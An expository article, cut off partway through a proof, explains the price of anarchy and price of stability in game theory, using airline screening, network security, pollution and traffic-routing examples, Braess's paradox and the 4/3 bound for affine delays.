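# Price of anarchy and price of stability in games with negative network externalities

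## Games in which one player's choice raises another's cost

The price of anarchy and the price of stability are two ratios in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Both compare the total cost when each person minimises only their own cost with the lowest total that a central planner could achieve. The comparison matters most where one person's choice makes things worse for others. For example, a driver who joins a busy road slows the cars already on it, and a firm that neglects its computers may pass a virus to its customers. Interpreting either ratio requires an exact definition of a stable outcome and of whose costs go into the total. The word "externality", used throughout the literature, also needs care.

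### Players, costs and equilibrium

A game consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a rule that fixes every player's cost once all of them have chosen. The players may be people, firms or whole countries. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, worked through a small example that serves for nearly all the definitions. Two airlines each decide whether to screen the bags that passengers check in with them. Screening costs 185 per trip. An airline that does not screen has a probability of 0.2 of loading a bomb that explodes on its own plane, and a probability of 0.1 of handing over a transferred bag that explodes on the other airline's plane. An explosion costs the airline that suffers it 1,000, and a second one adds nothing. Nobody checks transferred bags again, so screening stops only the bombs that come in through an airline's own desks. (The probabilities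 are absurd for real aviation, but they keep the arithmetic easy.)

An airline that screens while the other does not pays 185 and expects to lose 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 to transferred bags, for a total of 285. If neither screens, each expects to lose 200 to its own bags. In the 80% of cases where its own bags do no damage, it also expects to lose 100 to the other airline's bags, which adds 0.8 × 100 = 80 and brings the total to 280. The table gives the expected costs, with airline 1's first.

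| | Airline 2 screens | Airline 2 does not screen |
|---|---|---|
| Airline 1 screens | 185, 185 | 285, 200 |
| Airline 1 does not screen | 200, 285 | 280, 280 |

A Nash equilibrium is an outcome in which no player can lower its own cost by changing only its own choice. Screening by both airlines is an equilibrium, since an airline that stopped would raise its cost from 185 to 200. Screening by neither is also an equilibrium, since an airline that started alone would raise its cost from 280 to 285. If just one airline screens, either airline could lower its cost by switching, so that outcome is not an equilibrium. Each airline would save 95 if both went from not screening to screening, but the costlier outcome is still an equilibrium because neither airline can choose for the other.

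These two equilibria are pure, meaning that each player picks one strategy outright. In a mixed equilibrium, at least one player randomises and is indifferent between the strategies it mixes. Suppose each airline screens with probability $s$. The other then expects to pay $185 + 100(1-s)$ if it screens and $200s + 280(1-s)$ if it does not. Both costs equal 260 when $s = 1/4$. It is odd to imagine an airline randomising over bomb screening. Theorists keep mixed strategies because John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise, while some games have no pure equilibrium.

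The social cost of an outcome is the sum of all players' costs. Here it is 370 if both airlines screen, 485 if one does and 560 if neither does. The social optimum is the outcome with the lowest social cost, which in this game is screening by both, and this is also an equilibrium. If the price of screening rises to 220, screening by both still gives the lowest total, at 440, but it is no longer an equilibrium. Each airline now saves money by not screening, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for neither to screen, at a total of 560. Kunreuther and Heal point out that the game has then become a prisoner's dilemma, the standard case in which individually sensible choices leave everyone worse off. Passengers are not players in this game, so their deaths enter the social cost only to the extent that the airlines pay for them.

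### Harm to others, and its sign

Economists speak of an externality when the behaviour of some people affects the welfare of others. Jackson, Rogers and Zenou (2016), in *Networks*, give second-hand smoke as an example. The person deciding often leaves such effects out of account, at least in part, and so people do too much of what harms others and too little of what helps them. A negative network externality is a cost that a player's choice puts on others it is connected to, and which it does not pay itself. (The economics of technology uses "network externality" for something else, typically the benefit that owners of fax machines get when more people buy one.)

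Drivers who share a road can slow each other down. Suppose a trip takes as many minutes as there are cars on the road. Ten drivers then spend 100 minutes in total, and an eleventh raises the total to 121. The eleventh driver spends 11 of the 21 extra minutes, and the original ten spend one more minute each.

*Internalization of Externalities in Interdependent Security* (La, 2017) describes malware that reads the contacts on an infected machine and sends them bogus e-mails, so an owner who goes without protection exposes friends and colleagues too. Like the driver in the example, this owner harms others, but through inaction, and most days no harm results. The driver's harm is certain and falls in small, equal amounts on everyone on the road. When a computer is infected, the damage reaches the owner's contacts and then perhaps their contacts, and the harm to each person depends on the shape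 of the network and on that person's own precautions.

Much of the security literature describes the computer owner's situation in terms of positive rather than negative externalities. Kunreuther and Heal write that investment in protection produces positive externalities, but they also call the expected loss that an airline without screening causes its partner a negative externality. La uses both terms too. The two descriptions are consistent because the sign depends on the baseline. If airline 1 does not screen, its cost is 280 when airline 2 does not screen either and 200 when airline 2 does. Airline 2 therefore confers a benefit of 80 if it starts screening and does 80 worth of harm if it stops. The choice of baseline does not affect incentives. Kunreuther and Heal observe that a fine for leaving out protection and an equal subsidy for adopting it give an agent the same incentive, though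 they differ in who ends up paying. The exception is protection that diverts an attacker to someone else, such as the visible burglar alarms that Heal and Kunreuther discuss in *You Only Die Once* (2003), because the investment itself raises other people's costs.

### Substitutes and complements

An externality is the effect of other players' choices on a player's cost, which is distinct from their effect on the player's incentives. Choices about protection are strategic complements if others' protection makes a player's own more worthwhile, and strategic substitutes if it makes the player's own less worthwhile.

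In the airline example, the airlines' screening decisions are complements. Screening reduces an airline's expected loss by 200 when the other airline also screens, but by only 180 (from 280 to 100) when the other does not. An airline that screens may still lose a plane because the other did not, and its spending on screening is then wasted.

Kunreuther and Heal mention that El Al was the only airline at the time that also screened bags transferred from other carriers. If both airlines in the example did the same, an airline that screened would run no risk. Screening would save it 280 if the other airline did not screen and 200 if the other did, so the choices would be substitutes. The externality would keep its sign, because one airline's screening would still never hurt the other, and would still save the other 80 if the other did not screen.

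A little notation shows what happened. Write $C(x,y)$ for a player's cost when it chooses $x$ and its neighbour chooses $y$, with 1 for protecting and 0 for not. The neighbour's protection is worth $E(x) = C(x,0) - C(x,1)$ to the player, and the sign of $E$ is the sign of the externality. The player's own protection is worth $S(y) = C(0,y) - C(1,y)$, which counts the price of protection as well. Rearranging the four costs gives

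$$S(1) - S(0) = E(1) - E(0).$$

The left side is positive for complements, where a neighbour's protection helps a protected player more than an unprotected one, and negative for substitutes, where it helps the unprotected player more. In the original example, the benefit is 100 to a protected player and 80 to an unprotected one; with El Al's method, the benefits are 0 and 80. The fact that neither benefit is negative does not determine which is larger. For actions that come in degrees, Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, made the same distinction using derivatives. They define a spillover as the derivative of a player's payoff with respect to the others' action, and complementarity as a positive cross-derivative with respect to the player's own action and the others'.

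Strategic complements and strategic substitutes can each have positive or negative externalities. According to Jackson and colleagues, studying and crime are both complements because each becomes more rewarding when one's friends do more of it, but studying helps other people and crime hurts them. Vaccination is a substitute with a positive externality. Driving on a congested road is a substitute with a negative externality because each additional car delays the others and makes the road less attractive to them.

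Even specialists confuse negative externalities with substitutability. Heal and Kunreuther describe the externalities of vaccination as negative because other people's vaccinations make one's own less attractive. This is substitutability, and calling it a negative externality is confusing because a person's vaccination only benefits their neighbours. La puts it better, writing that anti-malware tools have positive externalities, which produce "negative network effects" by making the tools less valuable to everyone else.

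The sign of an externality depends on how the actions are named. It turns from positive to negative if the action is defined as "leaving the machine unprotected" instead of "protecting it". Neary (2026), in *When are complements and substitutes dual?*, proved for games with two actions that renaming them for both players on a link preserves the strategic relation between the players, while renaming them for only one player reverses it. Whether protection is a complement or a substitute is therefore a fact about the game, as long as the actions have the same names for everyone.

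### Several equilibria, or free-riding

Complements can create several equilibria. In the original airline game, both pure equilibria exist at any screening price between 180 and 200, and both airlines are better off in the one where they screen. Any comparison of equilibrium with the social optimum must therefore specify which equilibrium is meant. Cooper and John, who studied identical players with graded actions, proved that complementarity is necessary but not sufficient for more than one symmetric equilibrium (one in which all players do the same). Somewhere in the range, each player's best action must also rise at least one for one with everybody else's. The inefficiency of the equilibria in their model comes from spillovers rather than complementarity.

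When the players' investments are substitutes, each player has an incentive to free-ride. Suppose both airlines can screen as El Al did, at a price of 240. There are two pure equilibria, and in each exactly one airline screens. That airline pays 240 and the other pays 200, so each would rather the other did the screening. Both equilibria have the optimal total cost of 440. At a price of 300, free-riding makes the outcome inefficient. Neither airline screens, because screening would save it only 280, although screening by one of them would reduce the social cost from 560 to 500.

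In games with substitutes, a pure equilibrium may not exist. For example, if three players are in a ring and each wants to do the opposite of the player before, two neighbours must match whatever the players choose, and one of them will want to switch. Neary showed that a game with substitutes and no pure equilibrium exists on any network that contains a ring with an odd number of players. Games with complements always have at least one pure equilibrium.

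A single network can show both patterns, depending on how well protection works. *Coordination in Network Security Games* (Lelarge, 2012) models a large random network in which computers have ten neighbours on average. An unprotected computer suffers a successful direct attack with probability 0.01 and catches the infection from any infected neighbour with probability 0.5. Protection always stops direct attacks. If it also stops infection from neighbours, then by Lelarge's formulas it reduces a computer's risk of infection by 0.99 when nobody else has it, but by only 0.02 when 90% of owners do. Purchases are then substitutes throughout, so owners have a reason to wait for one another to buy. If a protected computer can still catch the infection from an infected neighbour with probability 0.1, the reduction starts at 0.36, rises to about 0.54 as protection spreads to nearly nine computers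 in ten, and falls to 0.01 when everyone has it. Each additional protected computer makes the others safer in both versions. But in the second, if protection costs 45% of the loss from an infection, there is one equilibrium in which nobody buys it and another in which about 96% of owners do.

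## The two ratios defined and told apart

In the original airline game, the better pure equilibrium has the optimal total cost of 370, and the worse one has a total cost of 560. The price of anarchy and the price of stability both measure the harm done by selfish choice by dividing an equilibrium's total cost by the optimal cost. The price of anarchy uses the worst equilibrium, which gives 560/370, or about 1.51, while the price of stability uses the best, which gives 370/370, or 1.

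### The formulas

Write $C(s)$ for the social cost of an outcome $s$, $s^*$ for the social optimum and $E(G)$ for the set of equilibria of a game $G$. Then

$$\text{PoA}(G) = \max_{s \in E(G)} \frac{C(s)}{C(s^*)}, \qquad \text{PoS}(G) = \min_{s \in E(G)} \frac{C(s)}{C(s^*)}.$$

Since no outcome has a lower cost than the optimum, $1 \le \text{PoS}(G) \le \text{PoA}(G)$. The two ratios are equal when all equilibria of the game have the same cost, as when there is only one.

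Most theorems concern a whole class of games $\mathcal{G}$ rather than a single one. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, define both ratios for a class as a supremum (the least upper bound, which is the maximum if there is one):

$$\text{PoA}(\mathcal{G}) = \sup_{G \in \mathcal{G}} \text{PoA}(G), \qquad \text{PoS}(\mathcal{G}) = \sup_{G \in \mathcal{G}} \text{PoS}(G).$$

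The second formula takes the ratio for the best equilibrium of each game, then the largest of these ratios across all games in the class. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias (2005), in *On the price of anarchy and stability of correlated equilibria*, proved that the price of stability is at most 1.6 for linear congestion games, in which the cost of each resource rises linearly with the number of its users. So every such game has some equilibrium whose total cost is at most 60% above the optimum, though the same game may have other equilibria with much higher costs. They also proved that no bound below about 1.577 would hold for the whole class.

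Both ratios require nonnegative costs. Adding a constant to every player's costs changes the ratios but not the players' incentives. Conventions differ when the optimal cost is zero. Roughgarden and Tardos (2007), in *Introduction to the Inefficiency of Equilibria*, set the ratio to 1 if the equilibrium cost is also zero and to infinity otherwise, while *Formalizing Cooperation and Competition* (2026) leaves 0/0 undefined.

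Many games are defined by payoffs instead of costs, so the worst equilibrium is the one with the lowest total payoff. The literature is inconsistent about how to write the ratios for these games. Chen and colleagues divide the optimum by the equilibrium, which gives a ratio of at least 1, while Roughgarden and Tardos divide the equilibrium by the optimum, which gives a ratio of at most 1. In the game of Chicken used in the University of Edinburgh lecture *Inefficiency of equilibria* (2026), the highest total payoff is 12, two pure equilibria are worth 9 each, and a mixed one is worth about 9.3. Counting all three equilibria, the price of anarchy is 4/3 under the first convention and 3/4 under the second, and the price of stability is 9/7 or 7/9. The meaning of a "low" price of anarchy in a payoff game therefore depends on the convention used.

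### Origins

In *Worst-case Equilibria* (1999), Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proposed dividing the worst equilibrium by the optimum and called the result the "coordination ratio". They had the internet in mind, where users and service providers act without a central authority. Earlier researchers had compared the optimum with the best equilibrium, but Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou thought this was the wrong way to measure the effect of a lack of coordination, because aiming for the best equilibrium already involves some implicit coordination.

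In their smallest example, two users each send one unit of traffic over one of two identical links. If each user picks a link by tossing a coin, they choose the same one half the time, and neither can do better by favouring one link. The busier link then carries 1.5 units on average, against 1 in the optimum, so the ratio is 3/2. They proved that the ratio never exceeds 3/2 on two identical links, however many users there are.

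They measured social cost by the load on the busiest link, though, not by the sum of the players' costs. Roughgarden and Tardos show how much this choice matters when $m$ users choose at random among $m$ links. As $m$ grows, the expected load on the busiest link grows without limit, roughly as $\log m / \log\log m$, while the optimum stays at 1. The sum of expected costs is only $2 - 1/m$ times its minimum.

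Papadimitriou introduced the name "price of anarchy" in 2001, and Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (2009) used it in the journal version of their paper. According to Roughgarden and Tardos, Schulz and Stier Moses first studied the price of stability in 2003, and Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues named it in *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation* (2004). Some of them had previously called it the "optimistic price of anarchy".

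Anshelevich and colleagues studied users who build a network together and split the cost of each link equally among those who use it. Suppose $k$ users need to get from the same start to the same destination by either a link that costs 1 or a link that costs $k$. If everyone uses the expensive link, each pays 1. A user who moved alone to the cheap link would also pay 1, so nobody has a reason to move, and the price of anarchy is $k$. Everyone using the cheap link is also an equilibrium, and it is optimal, so the price of stability is 1. They argued that users in real networks seldom start from nothing. A protocol proposes a solution, and each user can accept it or defect, so the protocol's designer should look for the best equilibrium.

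### What a planner can do with each

A planner who cannot influence anyone needs the price of anarchy. If it is 1.2 and the players settle in an equilibrium, their total cost will be at most 20% above the optimum, so taking full control of their choices would reduce that cost by at most a sixth. A planner who can propose an outcome but not enforce it needs the price of stability, which gives the lowest cost, relative to the optimum, of any outcome that nobody wants to leave.

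Two small games illustrate the difference. In the first, two factories share a lake. A factory pays 3 to treat its waste. If it dumps the waste instead, both factories each pay 2 more to clean the water they draw. The table lists factory 1's cost first.

| | Factory 2 treats | Factory 2 dumps |
|---|---|---|
| Factory 1 treats | 3, 3 | 5, 2 |
| Factory 1 dumps | 2, 5 | 4, 4 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Dumping saves a factory 1 whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to dump, at a total cost of 8. The optimal total is 6, so both ratios equal 4/3. With $n$ factories on the lake, each pays $2n$ in equilibrium and 3 in the optimum, so both ratios are $2n/3$, which is 20 for thirty factories. Over the class of all such games, both ratios are infinite because $n$ can be arbitrarily large.

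In the second game, two companies have connected computers. Each company can patch its machines at a cost of 1. If either company leaves its machines unpatched, an intruder gets in and causes each company 10 in damage.

| | Company 2 patches | Company 2 does not patch |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 patches | 1, 1 | 11, 10 |
| Company 1 does not patch | 10, 11 | 10, 10 |

If both companies patch, they are in equilibrium at a total cost of 2, which is the optimum. If neither patches, they are also in equilibrium, at a total cost of 20, because a company that patched alone would pay 1 and still suffer the damage of 10. The price of stability is therefore 1 and the price of anarchy is 10. If the damage were 1,000 instead of 10, the price of anarchy would be 1,000 and the price of stability would still be 1.

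A planner could recover the whole loss here by asking both companies to patch, as long as each expects the other to listen. If a company thinks the other will patch with probability $q$, it expects to pay $1 + 10(1-q)$ if it patches and 10 if it does not, so patching is better whenever $q$ is above 1/10. In the original airline game, the corresponding threshold is 1/4. A price of stability of 1 means that a planner can recommend an optimal equilibrium, but whether people follow the recommendation also depends on a threshold like this one, which neither ratio includes.

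### Which equilibria count

$E(G)$ can be defined to include only pure equilibria, or mixed ones as well. Theorists also use two larger sets, in which the players' random choices need not be independent.

In a correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, a mediator draws an outcome from a probability distribution that everyone knows, and tells each player privately what to do. The distribution is an equilibrium if no player, having heard its own instruction, expects to gain by doing something else. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a player must decide before hearing the instruction whether to follow the mediator or to commit to one fixed strategy. If $\pi$ is the distribution, $C_i$ is player $i$'s cost and $s_{-i}$ stands for the other players' strategies, the two conditions are

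$$\text{correlated:} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C_i(s) \mid s_i = x] \le \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C_i(y, s_{-i}) \mid s_i = x] \quad \text{for every instruction } x \text{ and alternative } y,$$

$$\text{coarse:} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C_i(s)] \le \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C_i(y, s_{-i})] \quad \text{for every alternative } y.$$

Every pure equilibrium is also a mixed equilibrium, every mixed equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which players randomize independently, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Moving to a broader class keeps all the existing equilibria and may add worse or better ones, so it never lowers the price of anarchy and never raises the price of stability.

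A third game shows both movements. Two farms share a well, and each either pumps freely or holds back. If both hold back, each has a cost of 2. If only one pumps, its cost is 0 and the other's is 6. If both pump, the well runs low and each has a cost of 8. The optimum is for both to hold back, for a total cost of 4, but either farm could then lower its own cost by pumping. In each of the two pure equilibria, one farm pumps and the other holds back, for a total of 6. In the mixed equilibrium, each farm pumps with probability 1/2, for an expected total of 8.

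Suppose a mediator chooses with equal probability among three outcomes: both farms hold back, only the first pumps, or only the second pumps. A farm told to pump knows that the other will hold back, so it does better by obeying. A farm told to hold back knows that the other is equally likely to pump or hold back. Its expected cost is 4 whether or not it obeys, so it has no reason to disobey. The expected total is $(4+6+6)/3 = 16/3$, less than in any Nash equilibrium. If the mediator replaces "both hold back" with "both pump", neither farm gains by disobeying, but the expected total rises to $(16+6+6)/3 = 28/3$.

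| Equilibria counted in the well game | Price of stability | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Pure | 3/2 | 3/2 |
| Pure and mixed | 3/2 | 2 |
| Correlated | 4/3 | 7/3 |

Correlated and coarse correlated equilibria coincide here because each player has only two strategies. In larger games, the gap between correlated and Nash equilibria can be very large. Chen and colleagues cite a result by Bradonjic and others that, in congestion games where each player picks a single resource, the ratio of the worst correlated equilibrium's cost to the worst Nash equilibrium's cost can grow exponentially with the number of players.

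One reason to count such outcomes is that players may be unable to find a Nash equilibrium. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (Roughgarden, 2018) presents evidence that no fast general method exists for computing one, even with two players. When players follow simple learning rules, by contrast, their average behaviour over time approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. A low price of anarchy for the coarse set is therefore a strong guarantee, but a high one is harder to interpret because coarse correlated equilibria can consist entirely of strictly dominated strategies, as *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) shows. A strategy is strictly dominated if the player has an alternative that is better whatever the others do.

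Researchers typically study the price of stability only for pure equilibria because, as Roughgarden and Tardos explain, a mixed equilibrium may randomise over outcomes that are not themselves equilibria. It is therefore unclear how a planner could present it as a single proposal. The correlated price of stability suits cases where there is instead a mediator who can keep instructions private.

### When no pure equilibrium exists

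If a game has no pure equilibrium, its pure price of anarchy and pure price of stability are undefined, because there is no equilibrium cost to put in the numerator. An example is rock-paper-scissors in which the winner pays nothing, the loser pays 4, and both players pay 3 after a draw. In every outcome, at least one player would pay less by switching. The usual remedy is to count mixed equilibria, since every finite game has at least one. In this game's mixed equilibrium, each player chooses among the three moves with equal probability and expects to pay 7/3, for a total of 14/3. The optimum is 4, the total cost of any outcome with a winner, so both ratios are 7/6.

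Allowing correlated equilibria does not change this figure, but allowing coarse correlated equilibria does. Suppose a mediator picks uniformly at random among the six outcomes that have a winner. Each player's expected cost is then 2, while a player who committed to rock in advance would have an expected cost of 7/3. The coarse price of stability is therefore 1. This distribution is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to play rock knows that the other will play paper or scissors, and would do better by playing scissors.

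Another remedy is to make theorems conditional on a pure equilibrium existing. *Public Goods Games in Directed Networks with Constraints on Sharing* (2025) studies people who either buy a good or rely on a neighbour to share it. When a buyer can share with only one neighbour, the price of stability is 1 if a pure equilibrium exists.

### Why a high price of stability is worse news

The price of stability never exceeds the price of anarchy, and when it is high, every equilibrium is much worse than the optimum. The patching game has a price of anarchy of 10, but an announcement might move the players to a better equilibrium. The lake game has a ratio of only 4/3, but no announcement will help, because each factory would still dump even after agreeing that treatment is best for both.

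Anshelevich and colleagues describe a game in which users abandon the optimal arrangement. Four users can share a link that costs 1.01, or each can use a private link, at prices of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. Sharing is optimal, and each user's share is 0.2525. The user whose private link costs 0.25 therefore leaves. The remaining three now owe about 0.337 each, so the one whose private link costs 1/3 leaves too, and the other two follow in turn. In the game's only equilibrium, all four use private links and spend about 2.08 in total. With $k$ users, the ratio of the equilibrium's total cost to the optimal cost can be made arbitrarily close to $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/k$, and they proved that the price of stability in games of this kind never exceeds this sum.

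Even where a good equilibrium exists, the planner has to find it. In the 2008 journal version, Anshelevich and colleagues proved that deciding whether one of their games has an equilibrium below a given cost is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large networks.

Private advice can sometimes achieve more than a public proposal. In the well game, it lowers the price of stability from 3/2 to 4/3. *On the Value of Correlation* (2012) splits the gap between the best Nash equilibrium and the optimum into two ratios for a payoff game of Aumann's. The best correlated equilibrium is worth 10/9 times as much as the best Nash equilibrium, and the optimum is worth 6/5 times as much as the best correlated equilibrium. The second ratio is called the "enforcement value", since only someone who can compel the players could achieve that further gain. In the lake game, a mediator cannot improve the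 outcome. Dumping is better for a factory whatever advice it receives, so the only correlated equilibrium, coarse or otherwise, is for both to dump. A fine of more than 1 for dumping would make both factories treat their waste.

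## Routing with very many drivers, where all equilibria cost the same

The lake game has equal prices of anarchy and stability because it has only one equilibrium. A road network can have many equilibria, but if each driver is a negligible part of the traffic, all the equilibria have the same social cost, so the two ratios are again equal. The largest possible ratio depends on how steeply delays rise with traffic, and hardly at all on the network's complexity.

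### The game and its equilibrium

A nonatomic routing game consists of a network of one-way roads and a fixed amount of traffic for each pair of origin and destination. Each road $e$ has a delay function $c_e(x)$, which gives the time that every driver on the road needs when it carries $x$ units of traffic. Delays are never negative, change continuously and never fall as traffic grows. The drivers form a continuum, like a fluid, so no single driver has a measurable effect on anyone's delay. The time on a route is the sum of the delays on its roads. If a traffic pattern $f$ puts $f_e$ units on road $e$, the social cost is the total travel time,

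$$C(f) = \sum_e f_e\, c_e(f_e).$$

The traffic researcher John Wardrop stated the equilibrium condition in 1952: journey times on all the routes in use are equal, and no unused route would be quicker (quoted in Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses, *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks*, 2004). In symbols, if some drivers use route $P$, then $c_P(f) \le c_Q(f)$ for every other route $Q$ with the same origin and destination. A traffic pattern that meets this condition is a Wardrop equilibrium. It is the Nash equilibrium of the nonatomic game, since each driver has a negligible effect on traffic and so doesn't change the delays by switching routes.

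### Pigou's two roads

The standard example goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920. One unit of traffic can take either of two roads to the same place. The wide road always takes an hour. The narrow road takes $x$ hours if a share $x$ of the drivers use it. The narrow road is faster unless everybody is on it, in which case both roads take an hour, so in equilibrium everybody takes the narrow road. Each driver takes an hour and the social cost is 1.

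If a planner puts a share $x$ of the drivers on the narrow road, the total travel time is $x^2 + (1-x)$, which is smallest at $x = 1/2$, where it equals $3/4$. The price of anarchy is therefore $4/3$. Roughgarden (2007), in *Selfish Routing and the Price of Anarchy*, notes that the planner's solution makes nobody worse off than in equilibrium, since half the drivers still take an hour and the other half now take 30 minutes. But any driver on the wide road could save half an hour by switching, so the solution does not last without control.

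### The exact size of the externality

The drivers on a road with $x$ units of traffic spend $x\,c(x)$ in total. Adding a little more traffic raises this total at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dx}\big[x\,c(x)\big] = c(x) + x\,c'(x).$$

The term $c(x)$ is the new driver's own travel time. The term $x\,c'(x)$, the marginal external cost, is the extra delay multiplied by the amount of traffic that suffers it, which is the negative externality that one more driver creates on that road. For the eleventh driver in the earlier example, it is $10 \times 1 = 10$ minutes. In Pigou's equilibrium, a driver on the narrow road spends an hour travelling and adds another hour in total to the other drivers' travel times, though each of them is delayed too little to notice. A driver on the wide road does not delay anyone.

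If $x\,c(x)$ is convex on every road, a traffic pattern is optimal exactly when every route in use has the lowest possible sum of $c(x) + x\,c'(x)$ over its roads. The optimum is therefore the Wardrop equilibrium of a game in which drivers count the delay they cause others as well as their own, which is the idea behind congestion tolls. For Pigou's two roads, $c(x) + x\,c'(x)$ equals 1 and $2x$, so the optimum is at $x = 1/2$.

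An equilibrium can be efficient even when the externality is large. Suppose every road's delay is proportional to its traffic, $c_e(x) = a_e x$. A driver's own delay plus the delay they add for others is then $2a_e x$, twice the delay on every road, and doubling all the delays does not change which route is fastest. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, conclude that equilibrium and optimum coincide in such networks, even though each driver adds as much delay for others as their own trip takes. Pigou's example is inefficient because drivers ignore an hour of added delay for others on one road and none on the other, which distorts their comparison of the two roads.

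### Why all equilibria have the same cost

Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten found the reason in 1956. They considered the function

$$\Phi(f) = \sum_e \int_0^{f_e} c_e(t)\,dt,$$

now known as the Beckmann potential. It adds up the delays as if the drivers had entered each road one after another and each had met only the traffic already there. The social cost, by contrast, counts the final delay for everyone.

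If a small amount $\varepsilon$ of traffic moves from route $P$ to route $Q$, the potential $\Phi$ changes by about $\varepsilon\,(c_Q(f) - c_P(f))$, because traffic on roads shared by both routes stays the same. The potential therefore falls whenever the drivers who move save time. At its minimum, nobody can save time by switching routes, so the minimum is a Wardrop equilibrium. Conversely, every equilibrium minimises $\Phi$, because delays never fall as traffic grows, which makes $\Phi$ convex, and every local minimum of a convex function is a global minimum.

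Suppose that $f$ and $g$ are both equilibria. Both minimise $\Phi$, so by convexity $\Phi$ is constant on the line segment between them. A sum of convex functions can be constant there only if each function is linear there. The integral for road $e$ is therefore linear between $f_e$ and $g_e$, so its derivative, the delay $c_e$, is constant. Every road thus has the same delay in both equilibria, and every driver has the same travel time. If $r_i$ units of traffic travel between the $i$-th origin and destination and the fastest route takes $L_i$, both equilibria cost $\sum_i r_i L_i$. The amount of traffic on each road may still differ. For example, if two roads each take an hour regardless of traffic, every split between them is an equilibrium with the same total cost.

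This result requires exact equilibria. Cheng and Jiang (2026) show in *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?* that outcomes can differ in cost if drivers tolerate routes slightly slower than the fastest.

The potential also gives a quick bound on the inefficiency. Call a delay function affine if it has the form $c(x) = ax + b$ with $a, b \ge 0$. On a road with such a delay, the potential is $\tfrac12 a f_e^2 + b f_e$ and the social cost is $a f_e^2 + b f_e$, so the potential counts the congestion at half its weight. The social cost is therefore at least $\Phi$ and at most $2\Phi$. If $f$ is an equilibrium and $f^*$ an optimum, then

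$$C(f) \le 2\Phi(f) \le 2\Phi(f^*) \le 2C(f^*).$$

Roughgarden and Tardos obtain the factor 2 this way, and the factor $d+1$ for polynomial delays of degree $d$ with nonnegative coefficients, but neither factor is the best possible.

### Braess's paradox

A new road can make the equilibrium worse for every driver. Dietrich Braess discovered this in 1968, in a German paper that Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger (2005) translated into English as *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning*. In the usual version of the example, one unit of traffic travels from $s$ to $t$, through either $v$ or $w$. The roads $s \to v$ and $w \to t$ each take $x$ hours when they carry $x$ units, and $v \to t$ and $s \to w$ each always take an hour. In equilibrium, which is also the optimum, half the drivers take each route and everyone takes $0.5 + 1 = 1.5$ hours.

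Suppose the city now opens a link from $v$ to $w$ that takes no time. A driver can reach $w$ through $v$ in at most an hour, so $s \to w$ is never quicker. For the same reason, $v \to t$ is never quicker than the link followed by $w \to t$. In equilibrium, all drivers take $s \to v \to w \to t$, and the trip takes $1 + 0 + 1 = 2$ hours. The old pattern is still optimal, so the price of anarchy rises from 1 to $4/3$.

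The external cost explains how this happens. Under the old pattern, the first driver to leave $v \to t$ for the new link saves half an hour but, by joining $w \to t$, delays the drivers there by half an hour in total, so the switch leaves the social cost unchanged. Later switches raise it. If a share $z$ of the drivers use the link and the rest split evenly, the drivers on the link take $1 + z$ hours, the others take $1.5 + z/2$, and the average is $1.5 + z^2/2$. The link stays faster until everyone uses it. On a web page titled *A Paradox on Traffic Networks*, Braess calls the phenomenon counterintuitive rather than a real paradox, since it only requires one to distinguish an equilibrium from an optimum.

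Correa and colleagues vary this network by giving $s \to v$ and $w \to t$ a capacity, or hard limit on traffic, of $1/2$ each and adding a direct road from $s$ to $t$ that takes $M$ hours, where $M$ is large. If half the drivers take $s \to v \to w \to t$, they fill both limited roads, and the other half can only use the direct road. Nobody can switch to a faster route with room on it, so this is an equilibrium, with a total cost of $(M+1)/2$. The even split between $v$ and $w$, which costs $1.5$, is also an equilibrium. The price of stability is therefore 1, while the price of anarchy is $(M+1)/3$, which grows without bound as $M$ increases. Correa and colleagues proved that capacities never raise the worst-case bound for the best equilibrium, so the upper bounds below still hold for the price of stability in networks with capacities.

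### The 4/3 bound for affine delays

Pigou's and Braess's examples both have a ratio of $4/3$, and Roughgarden and Tardos proved that no network with affine delays has a higher one, whatever its size or number of origins and destinations. *A geometric approach to the price of anarchy in nonatomic congestion games* (Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses, 2008) gives a proof that relies mostly on a drawing of a rectangle inside a triangle.

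Let $f$ be an equilibrium and $f^*$ an optimum. Freeze every road's delay at its equilibrium value $c_e(f_e)$. All drivers in $f$ are on fastest routes at these delays, so no other way of routing the same traffic can have a lower total at the frozen delays. In particular,

$$C(f) = \sum_e c_e(f_e)\, f_e \;\le\; \sum_e c_e(f_e)\, f^*_e.$$

This is the variational inequality for Wardrop equilibria. Its right side charges the optimal pattern the wrong delays. Correcting them gives

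$$C(f) \;\le\; C(f^*) + \sum_e \big(c_e(f_e) - c_e(f^*_e)\big)\, f^*_e.$$

It remains to bound the correction on each road. If $f^*_e \ge f_e$, the correction is zero or negative. Otherwise it is the area of a rectangle with width $f^*_e$ and height $c_e(f_e) - c_e(f^*_e)$. On a graph of the delay function, this rectangle has its upper edge at height $c_e(f_e)$, its left edge on the vertical axis and its lower right corner on the delay line. It therefore lies inside the triangle between the delay line, the vertical axis and the horizontal line at height $c_e(f_e)$. A rectangle placed like this covers at most half the triangle. The triangle, in turn, covers at most half of the large rectangle with width $f_e$ and height $c_e(f_e)$, whose area is the road's equilibrium cost. The correction is thus at most a quarter of that cost. In algebra, with $y = f^*_e$ and dropping the subscripts,

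$$a(f-y)\,y \;\le\; \tfrac14 a f^2 \;\le\; \tfrac14 (af+b)f.$$

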